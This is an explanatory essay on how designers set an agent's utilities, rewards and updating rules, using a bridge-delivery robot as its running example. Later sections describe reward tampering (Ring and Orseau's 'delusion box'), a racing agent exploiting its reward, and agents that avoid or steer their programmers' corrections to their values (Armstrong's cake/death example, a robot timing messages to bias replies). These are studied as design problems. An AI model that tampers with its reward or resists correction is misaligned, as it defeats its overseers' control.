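Many designers use reinforcement learning, in which they write a reward function instead of a utility table and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Utilities and rewards both assign numbers to outcomes. The agent uses utilities before it acts, to compare outcomes it may never experience, whereas a reward is a signal it receives after acting and learns from. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that "reward signal" would be a better name, since psychologists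 also use "reward" for objects and events, such as food.

Suppose a learning version of the bridge robot gets a reward of 10 for an early delivery, 7 for a late one and 0 for a failure. It stores one number for each route, an estimate of the expected reward. After each trip, it moves the estimate for that route a tenth of the way toward the reward it got. If the short route's estimate is 8 and the bridge is closed, the reward is 0 and the estimate drops to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A second closure lowers it to 6.48, below the long route's 7, and the robot starts taking the long route. The estimate serves as a derived utility, but the robot stores no probability of closure.

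In longer tasks, the learned estimate also includes later rewards, usually with less weight on distant ones. Researchers call a full set of such estimates a value function. The designer supplies the reward function, and the agent learns the value function from it.

Some researchers hold that a single reward number is enough to express any goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, note that Bowling and colleagues (2023) identified five axioms under which this is true. The exceptions include agents that can't compare some of their options and agents that care about risk itself. The axioms of expected utility exclude much the same cases, so a designer who replaces utilities with rewards doesn't remove these exceptions.

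A designer may also reward something that nobody wants for its own sake. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a system to play the team video game Dota. The developers wanted it to win, but they also rewarded events that experts thought would lead to winning. When they rewarded only wins and penalized only losses, the system trained about ten times more slowly. For the board game Go, by contrast, a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss was enough when combined with search.

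### Searching for the best reward

If the reward needn't match the goal, the designer can look for whichever reward produces the best results. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. It starts with an agent A, a set of reward functions it could have, and a probability distribution over the environments it might face. An agent that lives out its life in environment E with reward function r produces a history h. A separate fitness function F gives each history a score. The optimal reward function is

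r* = the r that maximizes the expected value of F(h),

where the expectation is over environments and whatever chance events occur in them. The agent never sees F. It learns from r alone, and F only determines how well r has served. The term "fitness" comes from evolution, but F can be anything the designer wants.

Their first experiment put an agent in a grid of 36 squares. Walls with gaps in them divided the grid into four rooms. Food was in one corner of the grid and water in another, and these corners differed between environments but stayed fixed for an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

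The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for every action in every state and adjusts it after each step, much as the learning robot does. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations. The best was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
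|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent that is hungry and thirsty does worse by this table than one that is only hungry. The difference, 0.04, is a penalty for thirst, although thirst as such has no effect on fitness. A reward function that copied fitness would have no such penalty. Many of the other candidates outperformed even the best of those copies throughout the agent's life, and every one that did so penalized thirst. (The bottom row matters less, because the agents were so seldom free of hunger.)

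Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and a penalty of 0.04 helped most. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made being free of thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

The reward function that copied fitness most simply, with a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues think this is because it can't use negative rewards to encourage exploration. The agent starts with estimates of each action's value that are close to zero. If it gets a small negative reward at every step when it is hungry, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries something new. A reward of zero doesn't encourage it to try new actions in this way.

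The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box held food, but once the agent opened it, the food was available for only one step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. As in the first experiment, eating added 1 to fitness. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions based on hunger and the state of the boxes.

In one condition, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first half, so no reward function could produce any fitness during that time. The best reward function for that condition gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box was worth something to the agent even when the box was empty. The agent learned to open boxes during the first half, and when food appeared it could eat at close to its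 full rate. An agent with the best copy of fitness still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. The best reward function also gave 0.5 for eating with both boxes open and only 0.3 with one open, and the agent ran back and forth between the boxes, which produced more fitness than staying at one.

### When should the installed utilities differ from the designer's?

These results depend on the agent's limitations. If an agent knew exactly how food and water worked and could plan its whole life in advance, the designer could do no better than to give it the fitness function as its utility function. The agent would then choose the plan with the highest expected fitness. It would still drink, because drinking would have derived utility by enabling it to eat. The agent in the experiment knew none of this at the start and had limited time to learn it. The thirst penalty gave it an early signal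 that drinking mattered, which it would otherwise have discovered slowly.

A designer may therefore do best to install utilities that differ from their own when the agent learns slowly, plans badly or starts with a poor prior. For example, the cautious bridge robot's starting probability of 0.4 keeps it away from the bridge. If the designer adds a bonus of 1.5 for reaching the bridge, the short route's score rises from 6 to 7.5 and the robot goes to look. The visit has no value in itself, but the designer gains from it if the bridge is in fact closed only one day in five.

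If the bridge is closed on 40% of days, a permanent bonus is a mistake. The robot would keep taking the short route, which is worth 6 by the designer's utilities, when it could get 7. A bonus that ends after thirty trips avoids most of that loss. A thirst penalty would only do harm in a world where thirsty agents could eat. Mathewson reports that the developers of Sony's racing system for the video game Gran Turismo rewarded it for its progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the system learned to follow that car and collect the reward without risking a collision. The developers then added a reward for overtaking.

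With the method of Singh and colleagues, the designer also has to choose basic values, because someone must supply F. The designer no longer has to guess which rewards will serve F, but only if they can simulate the agent's life thousands of times under each candidate reward. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, F was a count of meals, but a designer who wants a household robot to be considerate has no such count to use.

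### What do the utilities apply to?

The bridge table gives a utility to the outcome "the parcel arrives late", but the robot has only camera images, wheel readings and messages, so the designer has to connect these to the table. One option is to attach the utilities directly to the observations, as in AIXI, which receives its reward as part of its input.

Suppose the robot gets 10 whenever its camera shows the parcel on the customer's doorstep. If it can tape a photograph of that scene over the lens, it gets 10 for certain, compared with an expected 8 for crossing the bridge. In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version of this problem, in which a "delusion box" lets an agent replace its own observations. They argued that an agent built to maximize reward would use the box.

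Bill Hibbard, another computer scientist, proposed a remedy in 2012 called model-based utility functions. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. A robot built this way can predict that after it tapes up the photograph, the camera will show a delivered parcel while the real one is still on board. Its utilities depend on the parcel's location in the model, so it assigns this outcome a utility of 0.

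Hibbard's remedy requires the designer to write the utility function before the robot has learned its model, so the designer can't refer to the part of the model that represents the parcel. Hibbard suggested writing a specification for the agent to match against structures in its model. For the parcel, this might be a box of a certain size that moves when the robot carries it. He accepted that such a specification assumes something about the environment and won't work in every possible one. The match may also fail later. If the robot's model improves enough to distinguish a parcel from its contents, the robot has to decide how the old utility applies to a parcel that arrives empty.

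Both approaches assume that utilities apply to some complete state or history. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (abramdemski, 2020) argues that this assumption is unnecessary. The post criticizes "reductive utility", the view that an agent's utility function computes a number from a full physical description of the universe. If that description lists only particles and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to include a way to detect beauty from the particles.

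Requiring that a computer can calculate the utility also rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A complete history is an endless string, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the string for a 1 and output 10 when it finds one. If the string is all zeros, the program searches forever and never outputs −10.

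The alternative in the post comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their theory gives utilities to events, which are propositions such as "the bridge is open". An event need not settle everything, and there may always be more detail to add. The utilities only have to agree with one another when the agent does add detail. For an event E and any further proposition A,

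U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

Suppose the robot will take the short route and assigns "the bridge is open" a probability of 0.8 and a utility of 10. It then splits this into "open and dry", with probability 0.6 and utility 11, and "open and icy", with probability 0.2 and utility 7. The formula gives (0.6 × 11 + 0.2 × 7) / 0.8 = 10, so the utilities are consistent. The robot could keep dividing "open and icy" without ever reaching a complete description of the world.

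This theory can also handle the button. In the post's example, an agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. The agent can compute these values without evaluating an endless string, and it can see that pressing the button now is worth 10.

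The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing abramdemski's post, agreed that utilities over microscopic physics are a problem but doubted the solution. She argued that a utility function can apply to large-scale things such as people, while the agent learns the underlying physics separately. In her version of the button example, someone chooses a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily generate such histories, but no computer can calculate the probability that the button ever goes down. The agent therefore cannot compute its expected utility, just as it could not compute its utility in the original example.

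Kosoy's other complaint, which matters more to a designer, is that to be usable the theory would need to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their utilities in light of what it observes. The bridge table already consists of propositions, so the robot doesn't need a complete description of the world. But it still needs a way to tell from its camera whether "the parcel arrives late" is true, which is Hibbard's matching problem again.

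### When nobody writes a utility function

A large language model has no utility table. Its developers choose the text it learns to predict words from, then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, often through a reward function that predicts those ratings. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, but the developers don't set any of them as the value of an outcome.

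The developers still influence what the model prefers, but indirectly. The reward function is part of the training procedure, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing it with the model's own values. If the model has utilities, they result from training, and the developers have to discover them by experiment. A utility function that fits the model's choices is enough for the description reading, but the stored-quantity reading also requires something inside the model that causes those choices.

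### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues looked for such a function in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked each model again and again which of two it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. Because the answers varied, the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome fluctuates around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

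P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time.

The fit was closer for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from activity inside the networks. This somewhat supports the stored-quantity reading, although it doesn't show that the activity causes the choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure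 with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

One criticism of these tests is that a function can fit most choices well even if the choices don't come from a single set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a model's answers may come from several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Mazeika and colleagues' formula can't produce such a cycle, because one option beats another more than half the time only if its mean utility is higher.

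Chawla and colleagues found cycles of this kind. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. The cycles are stronger evidence of inconsistency than the team's statistical test, which assumes equal noise for every option, unlike Mazeika and colleagues' formula. Two of the tasks had factual answers, and some models seemed to use four or more rankings even when asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Several rankings may therefore reflect unsettled beliefs as well as competing values.

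The fitted utilities also depend on what the model is doing when it answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices in five contexts, with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model traded one outcome against another also shifted, and for the median pair the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. A single utility function could still describe all these choices if each outcome also specified the context, but it would then need five times as many entries.

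## By what rules do the agent's probabilities and utilities change?

A designer who has given the bridge robot its first probabilities and utilities must also decide what will change them. Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing probabilities and has several arguments in its favor, but no comparable rule exists for basic utilities.

### Conditionalization

Suppose the site office radios the robot each morning to report the bridge "open" or "closed", and that these reports are right 90% of the time, whichever state the bridge is in. Before the radio comes on, the robot faces four possibilities:

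| | Office reports "closed" | Office reports "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed (0.2) | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Bridge open (0.8) | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

The office reports "closed". This rules out the right-hand column, so the robot sets both entries in that column to 0. The two remaining entries add up to 0.26, so it divides each by 0.26 to make them add up to 1. The probability that the bridge is closed is now 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The short route's expected utility drops from 8 to 3.1, and the robot goes round.

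In general, when an agent learns E, its new probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Since P(H and E) is the same as P(E given H) × P(H), this can also be written as Bayes' theorem:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

*Bayesian Epistemology* gives an intuitive reason for dividing every surviving entry by the same number. The office has reported "closed" in both remaining possibilities, so the report isn't evidence for one over the other, and the ratio of their probabilities should stay 9 to 4.

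Odds are often easier to work with. The odds of closed to open begin at 1 to 4. A "closed" report is nine times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open, so the odds become 9 to 4. A second, independent "closed" report would make them 81 to 4, a probability of 0.95. If the first report had been "open", the probability of closure would have fallen to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

The designer had to supply the 90% as well as the 0.2. Both numbers are part of the first prior, and together they determine in advance how the robot will respond to either report.

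### Two arguments for the rule

The robot could follow some other rule. For example, a designer who distrusts the office might make the robot move its probability only to 0.5 after a "closed" report, although the robot's table implies 0.69. The philosopher David Lewis devised an argument against such rules, the diachronic Dutch book, which Paul Teller published in 1973. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and in a diachronic one the bets come at different times.

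Before the office reports, a bookie sells the robot a ticket for $69.23. The ticket pays $100 if the bridge is closed, and the bookie will refund the price if the office reports "open". This is a fair bet by the robot's current probabilities. If the office then reports "closed", the robot's probability that the bridge is closed moves to 0.5, so it will sell the ticket back for $50. It then loses $19.23 whether or not the bridge is closed. If the office reports "open", the robot gets its refund and breaks even.

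Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with a side bet that makes the loss certain. For the robot, the side bet would pay $14.23 if the office reports "closed" and cost $5 otherwise, which is also fair by the robot's probabilities. With this bet added, the robot loses $5 in every case. If the rule instead moved the robot's probability above 0.69, the bookie would take the opposite side of each bet. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, notes that Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that no strategy of this kind works against an agent that conditionalizes, provided that exactly one of the propositions it might learn is true.

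The bookie must know the robot's rule before the report arrives. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that the strategy doesn't work against someone who follows no rule and picks new probabilities only after learning the evidence. A designed agent whose rule is in its program can't avoid the strategy this way.

David Christensen and other philosophers object that the argument resembles a case of two people who disagree. A bookie can profit by buying a ticket from one and selling it to the other at a higher price, but this doesn't show that either is irrational. These philosophers ask why the robot's earlier and later probabilities should have to fit together any better. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, replies that all these losses come from a type of uncorrected fault that computer scientists call a Byzantine failure. An agent with such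 faults is equally open to ordinary Dutch books, so Miller sees no principled reason to count only the ordinary Dutch books as signs of irrationality. In any case, Christensen's objection has less force for a designer, because the same owner pays for both the morning and afternoon bets.

The second argument needs no bookie. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, ask which updating plan an agent should expect to leave it with the most accurate probabilities. The robot can compare plans using the penalty that the designer used to question the site manager, (1 − p)² if the bridge is closed and p² if it is open. Suppose it plans to move to x after a "closed" report and to y after an "open" one. Its expected penalty is

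0.18 × (1 − x)² + 0.08 × x² + 0.02 × (1 − y)² + 0.72 × y².

The sum of the first two terms is smallest when x is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the sum of the last two is smallest when y is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. Conditionalization gives these same values, and they make the expected penalty about 0.075. Setting x to 0.5 instead raises the penalty to 0.084. Believing every report completely gives 0.10, and ignoring the reports gives 0.16. Greaves and Wallace prove that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy for any measure on which each set of probabilities has the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from those same probabilities.

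The same reasoning works for utilities. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) describes a proof by Peter Brown that conditionalizing before acting always maximizes expected utility. If the robot conditionalizes, it goes round after "closed" and crosses after "open", with an expected utility of 9.02. If it moved its probability only to 0.25 after a "closed" report, it would cross every time, and its expected utility would be only 8.

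In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) objects that Greaves and Wallace's proof depends on two conditions. The propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true, and the agent must be certain that whatever it learns is true. Suppose the designer treats a "closed" report as the robot's learning that the bridge is closed. The office is wrong one time in ten, so the second condition fails. Conditionalizing on "the bridge is closed" would raise the robot's probability of a closed bridge to 1, which is the plan with the penalty of 0.10. Schoenfield proves that the best plan in general is to conditionalize on having learned the proposition, rather than on the proposition itself.

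A designer can meet both conditions by treating the message's arrival as the evidence, as in the table above. Exactly one of the two messages arrives, and the robot can be certain which, so Schoenfield's rule agrees with ordinary conditionalization. This fails if the robot can't tell which message it received.

Both arguments evaluate the rule using the robot's own prior, so even a robot that starts with a foolish prior expects to do best by conditionalizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports a proof by Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew that doesn't rely on expectations calculated from the prior. If an agent plans to do anything but conditionalize, some other combination of prior and plan has greater total accuracy in every possible state of the world. But the proof rules out only a mismatch between the prior and the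 plan, so an agent can still have a foolish prior if it plans to conditionalize.

### Evidence the agent isn't sure of

Suppose static covers the radio message, and the robot ends up 70% confident that the office reported "closed". Conditionalization doesn't apply, since the robot has become certain of neither message. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the two results that conditionalization would have given:

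0.7 × 0.692 + 0.3 × 0.027 = 0.49.

The robot still goes round. If its confidence in the message were 1, Jeffrey's rule would give the same answer as the ordinary one.

Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.7 as an input, so something else, such as the robot's audio software, has to produce it. Jonathan Weisberg has also shown that the rule can keep two propositions independent when they should no longer be. Suppose someone glances at a jelly bean and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is deceptive, her confidence should drop. But before the glance, learning about the lighting would not have changed her confidence that the bean was red. Jeffrey's rule preserves that independence, so her confidence stays high. A designer can avoid this by conditionalizing on the raw sound instead, but must then supply the probability of each sound given each message and amount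 of static.

Jeffrey's rule removes the need for certainty, but it doesn't help with three other limits on conditionalization.

### Hypotheses with zero probability

If P(H) is 0, then P(H and E) is 0 for every E, so dividing by P(E) gives H an updated probability of 0. A robot that starts with probability 0 that the bridge is closed will still try to cross after a thousand "closed" reports, treating each one as an error. If its designer had also programmed it to be certain that the office is never wrong, the first "closed" report would have probability 0, and the formula would require the robot to divide by zero.

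The usual advice is to avoid probabilities of zero. Some philosophers defend a norm called regularity, under which an agent gives every possibility some probability. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) defends a weaker norm, humility, which rules out probabilities of 0 and 1 for claims about what the agent hasn't observed. Evidence can raise even a tiny starting probability enough to change what the agent does. If the robot starts with a one-in-a-million probability of closure, six independent "closed" reports multiply the odds by 9⁶, or 531,441. The probability rises to 0.35, and the robot takes the long route.

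Even if the first prior has no zeros, conditionalization creates new ones. Whatever the robot learns gets a probability of 1 and keeps it, while everything incompatible with it stays at 0. If the robot records as certain that the office reported "closed", and later discovers that a prankster sent the message, the rule gives it no way to take the certainty back.

Isaac Levi and Michael Titelbaum have proposed a generalization that does. If two possibilities fit everything the agent is certain of at each of two times, the ratio of their probabilities should be the same at both times. When the robot withdraws its certainty about the report, the odds of closed to open therefore return to 1 to 4, though learning about the prankster may then change them for other reasons. The generalization doesn't determine when the agent should give up a certainty. William Harper and Levi gave axioms for that,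 which are now part of the theory of belief revision. The generalization also can't raise the probability of a possibility that the designer set to 0 at the start, since there is no earlier ratio to restore.

### Possibilities the agent never thought of

Suppose the bridge can also be raised to let ships through. The designer never thought of this, so the robot's table has no column for it, and the robot assigns it no probability, not even 0. Philosophers call discovering such a possibility "awareness growth". *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) divides learning a wholly new proposition into two updates. The agent first becomes aware of the proposition, a step that has no standard rule, and then applies the standard rule of conditionalizing on its being true.

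For the first step, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism in 2013. For any two events A and B that the agent already had in view,

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

The robot must therefore keep the probabilities of "closed" and "open" in the ratio 1 to 4. If it gives "raised" a probability of 0.05, "closed" becomes 0.19 and "open" becomes 0.76. The rule doesn't supply the 0.05, which is a new prior.

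Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) observes that the existence of a concept may itself be evidence about possibilities the agent already knew of. A bridge that can be raised has machinery that can break down, so the robot may have good reason to abandon the 1 to 4 ratio of closed to open. The paper proposes a more general rule that adds a conditioning step. Reverse Bayesianism is the case in which that step changes nothing.

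The designer could instead include a catch-all possibility, "something else", from the start and give it a probability of 0.05. When the robot hears about the ships, it can divide the 0.05, giving perhaps 0.04 to "raised" and keeping 0.01 for further surprises. Critics say that no one can justify a probability for a proposition with such obscure content. De Canson argues that such a probability is no harder to justify than any other probability about the unobserved. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) describes later work by Karni and Vierø that also allows for agents that expect to become aware of new things.

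A robot choosing a route also needs a utility for taking the short route if "something else" is the case. The designer has to enter that number without knowing whether "something else" is a passing ship or a collapsed span.

### Learning by calculation

Suppose the robot has always had the bridge's timetable in memory. The bridge closes for maintenance every seventh day, counting from March 3. Today is August 18, exactly 24 weeks later, so the bridge is closed. Until the robot does the arithmetic, it may well be using a probability of 0.2 that the bridge is closed. When it finishes, it should go round, although it has observed nothing new.

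Conditionalization cannot account for this change. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, and "the timetable and the date together imply closure" is a logical truth, so an agent that obeyed those laws would have been sure of it all along. *Bayesian Epistemology* discusses a case from 1915, when Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity implied a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. The discovery rightly raised his confidence in the theory, although he had made no new observation.

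In 1983, Daniel Garber, Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto each proposed treating the logical fact as something the agent can learn. The robot would begin with, say, a probability of 1/7 that the timetable implies closure today, then conditionalize on the result of its calculation. Bas van Fraassen objected that this conflicts with the laws of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1. Garber's version had already relaxed the laws for some logical truths, and other philosophers have relaxed them for all. A designer who relaxes the laws has to decide which ones the robot's probabilities must still obey, and also has to supply priors for the results of calculations.

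The philosopher John Earman combined this problem with awareness growth. In his example, a physics student first hears of general relativity when she is told that it implies the facts about Mercury. Her confidence in Newton's theory drops. She can't have conditionalized on what she was told, because she had never considered that claim and had no earlier probability for it.

### Derived utilities move, basic utilities don't

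When the office reported "closed", the utility of the short route fell from 8 to 3.1, because the robot recalculated this derived utility from the new probabilities. The 10, the 7 and the 0 in its table didn't change, though an observer might think the robot had stopped liking the bridge.

A utility that looks basic can still change in this way if its outcome is described coarsely. For example, the robot values "the bridge is open" at 10, the weighted average of 11 for "open and dry" and 7 for "open and icy". If it learns that there is ice, the utility of "the bridge is open" drops to 7, but the utilities of the two more specific outcomes don't change.

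The robot has no similar rule for revising the 11 and the 7. It can use the office's report to revise its probabilities about the bridge because its prior contains a probability for each report in each state. An ordinary utility table doesn't link what the robot might observe to how much an outcome is worth for its own sake. The designer could program the robot to lower the 7 whenever it rains, and neither the laws of probability nor the axioms of expected utility would give any basis for calling this a good or bad response to the evidence.

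London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, come closest to giving a rule. They observe that the standard arguments for maximizing expected utility assume an agent with settled values, and study agents that can make their values more precise. For example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. Dividing it looks like a loss to each until they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing it suits them both.

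London and Mohseni require that an agent's present utility for an option equal the utility it expects to give the option after reflection. Suppose the long route allows the robot to leave the parcel either with a neighbor or in a shed. The robot expects that after reflection it will value one place at 9 and the other at 5, but it doesn't yet know which. If it thinks it is equally likely to use either place, the requirement makes the long route worth 7 now. After reflection, the robot can pick the place worth 9, which beats the bridge's 8. London and Mohseni prove that such reflection has positive expected utility under broad conditions.

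London and Mohseni's requirement is much weaker than conditionalization. Conditionalization fixes the robot's new probability at 0.69, given the prior and the report. Their requirement allows a present utility of 7 to be followed by utilities of 9 and 5, 8 and 6, or any others with an expected value of 7. They also intend their theory for agents that are working out commitments they already have, not for agents that acquire new ones.

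### Learning which utilities are right

A designer can get more use out of Bayes' theorem by treating the right utility function as an unknown fact. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents of this kind, which he called value learners. The agent has a set of candidate utility functions and a fixed rule that gives each candidate a probability in light of the agent's history, meaning everything it has done and observed. To score an action, it considers each complete history h that might follow:

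score = sum over h of P(h given the action) × [sum over U of P(U given h) × U(h)].

Suppose the bridge robot's designer can't decide whether the customer is patient or hurried. Late delivery should have a utility of 9 if the customer is patient and 5 if hurried. The other two utilities are 10 and 0 either way. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each candidate utility, so late delivery has an expected utility of 7. The robot takes the bridge, which has an expected utility of 8.

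Now suppose the robot can message the customer first. The designer's rule is that a patient customer replies "no rush" 80% of the time and "hurry" 20% of the time, and a hurried customer does the reverse. After "no rush", the patient candidate has a probability of 0.8, so late delivery is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 and the robot takes the long route. After "hurry", late delivery is worth 5.8 and the robot takes the bridge. The two replies are equally likely, so asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.1. The robot will ask if doing so reduces utility by less than 0.1.

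It seems that this robot learns its basic utilities. But *value learners and wireheading*, a blog post on Dewey's proposal, points out that the formula amounts to one fixed utility function over histories. For this robot, the fixed function is:

| | Early | Late | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer replied "no rush" | 10 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Customer replied "hurry" | 10 | 5.8 | 0 |

A robot that stored these six numbers and had never heard of candidates would behave in exactly the same way.

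Dewey acknowledges in his abstract that the designer must tell the agent "what constitutes evidence about that utility function". The robot can't discover this itself. It can check the office's 90% by going to the bridge, but it can't observe the right utility function to check how often "no rush" goes with patience. If the designer should have asked the customer's employer instead of the customer, the robot can't learn that from the customer's replies.

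### Why an agent may resist or steer the change

An agent that is about to acquire new utilities already has some, and these may give it reasons to interfere with the change. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths. It gives each a probability of 0.5 and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which is right, and will adopt whatever they answer.

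Suppose the agent judges its future acts by its present utilities, under which each cake and each death is worth 0.5. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it will end up with either one cake, worth 0.5, or three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. The bridge robot would make the same mistake if it valued late delivery at 7 whatever the customer replied. Asking would then score 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5, less than the 8 it gets by crossing at once.

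Dewey's formula avoids this because it evaluates each future using the probabilities the candidates will have in that future. For Armstrong's agent, asking now scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

A problem remains if the agent has worked out that the programmers will answer "cake", but its utilities don't change until it hears them say so. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, it will still value a cake and a death at 0.5 each, and will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to hear the answer. If three cakes were as easy to make as one death, it would instead go to great lengths to get the answer "cake".

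Steering can be less obvious. The bridge robot might discover that customers who get its message at midnight always reply "no rush". If the designer's rule counts every "no rush" the same, a midnight message is certain to lead to late delivery, worth 8.2, while an honest question is worth only 8.1, so the robot sends its messages at midnight. A rule that took the hour into account would treat a midnight reply as no evidence, and the robot would gain nothing by choosing that hour.

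An agent that conditionalizes can't steer its own beliefs like this. Before the office's report, the bridge robot expects its later probability of closure to be 0.26 × 0.692 + 0.74 × 0.027, which is 0.2, the probability it already has. Armstrong proposes a matching requirement for utilities, "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, a candidate's expected later probability must equal its current probability. The robot violates this requirement because at midnight it can raise the patient candidate's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 at will.

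Armstrong shows that the requirement must also hold conditional on every fact. Suppose the agent can make either cakes or deaths, three of whichever is easier or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It will find out before it acts, and expects a utility of 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it whether the right option is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent knows the answer will be "the hard one". Hearing this would reduce its expected utility to 1, so it avoids the source. The probabilities of cakes and deaths being right are still 0.5 each on average, so the simpler requirement doesn't rule this out. Armstrong isn't sure how to build an agent that meets the full requirement, or whether it is too strict to be useful.

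His alternative is to compensate the agent for the change. Suppose it has utility function u, and a signal will replace u with v. At the switch, the agent's utility function becomes

v − (expected v if the switch happens) + (expected u if it doesn't).

If the agent expects 8 by u without the switch and 5 by v with it, its new utility function is v − 5 + 8. It expects 8 either way, so it has no reason to block the signal or to cause it. The added numbers are constants, so after the switch the agent simply pursues v.

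This indifference has drawbacks. Before the switch, the agent will give up any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain in u. It also has no reason to protect the machinery that receives the signal, and it may build other agents without that machinery.

Armstrong's agent accepts a new utility function only when the change happens the way its program prescribes, and it resists any other change to its values. It can't use u or v to decide which signals should count, because its designer already decided that. Dewey's agent has an equally fixed link from evidence to value, and in an ordinary conditionalizing robot the first prior determines the response to every series of reports it could receive. A designer could let an agent revise any of these fixed parts, but would then have to give it a rule for the revisions.

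## Does the starting point itself need a justification?

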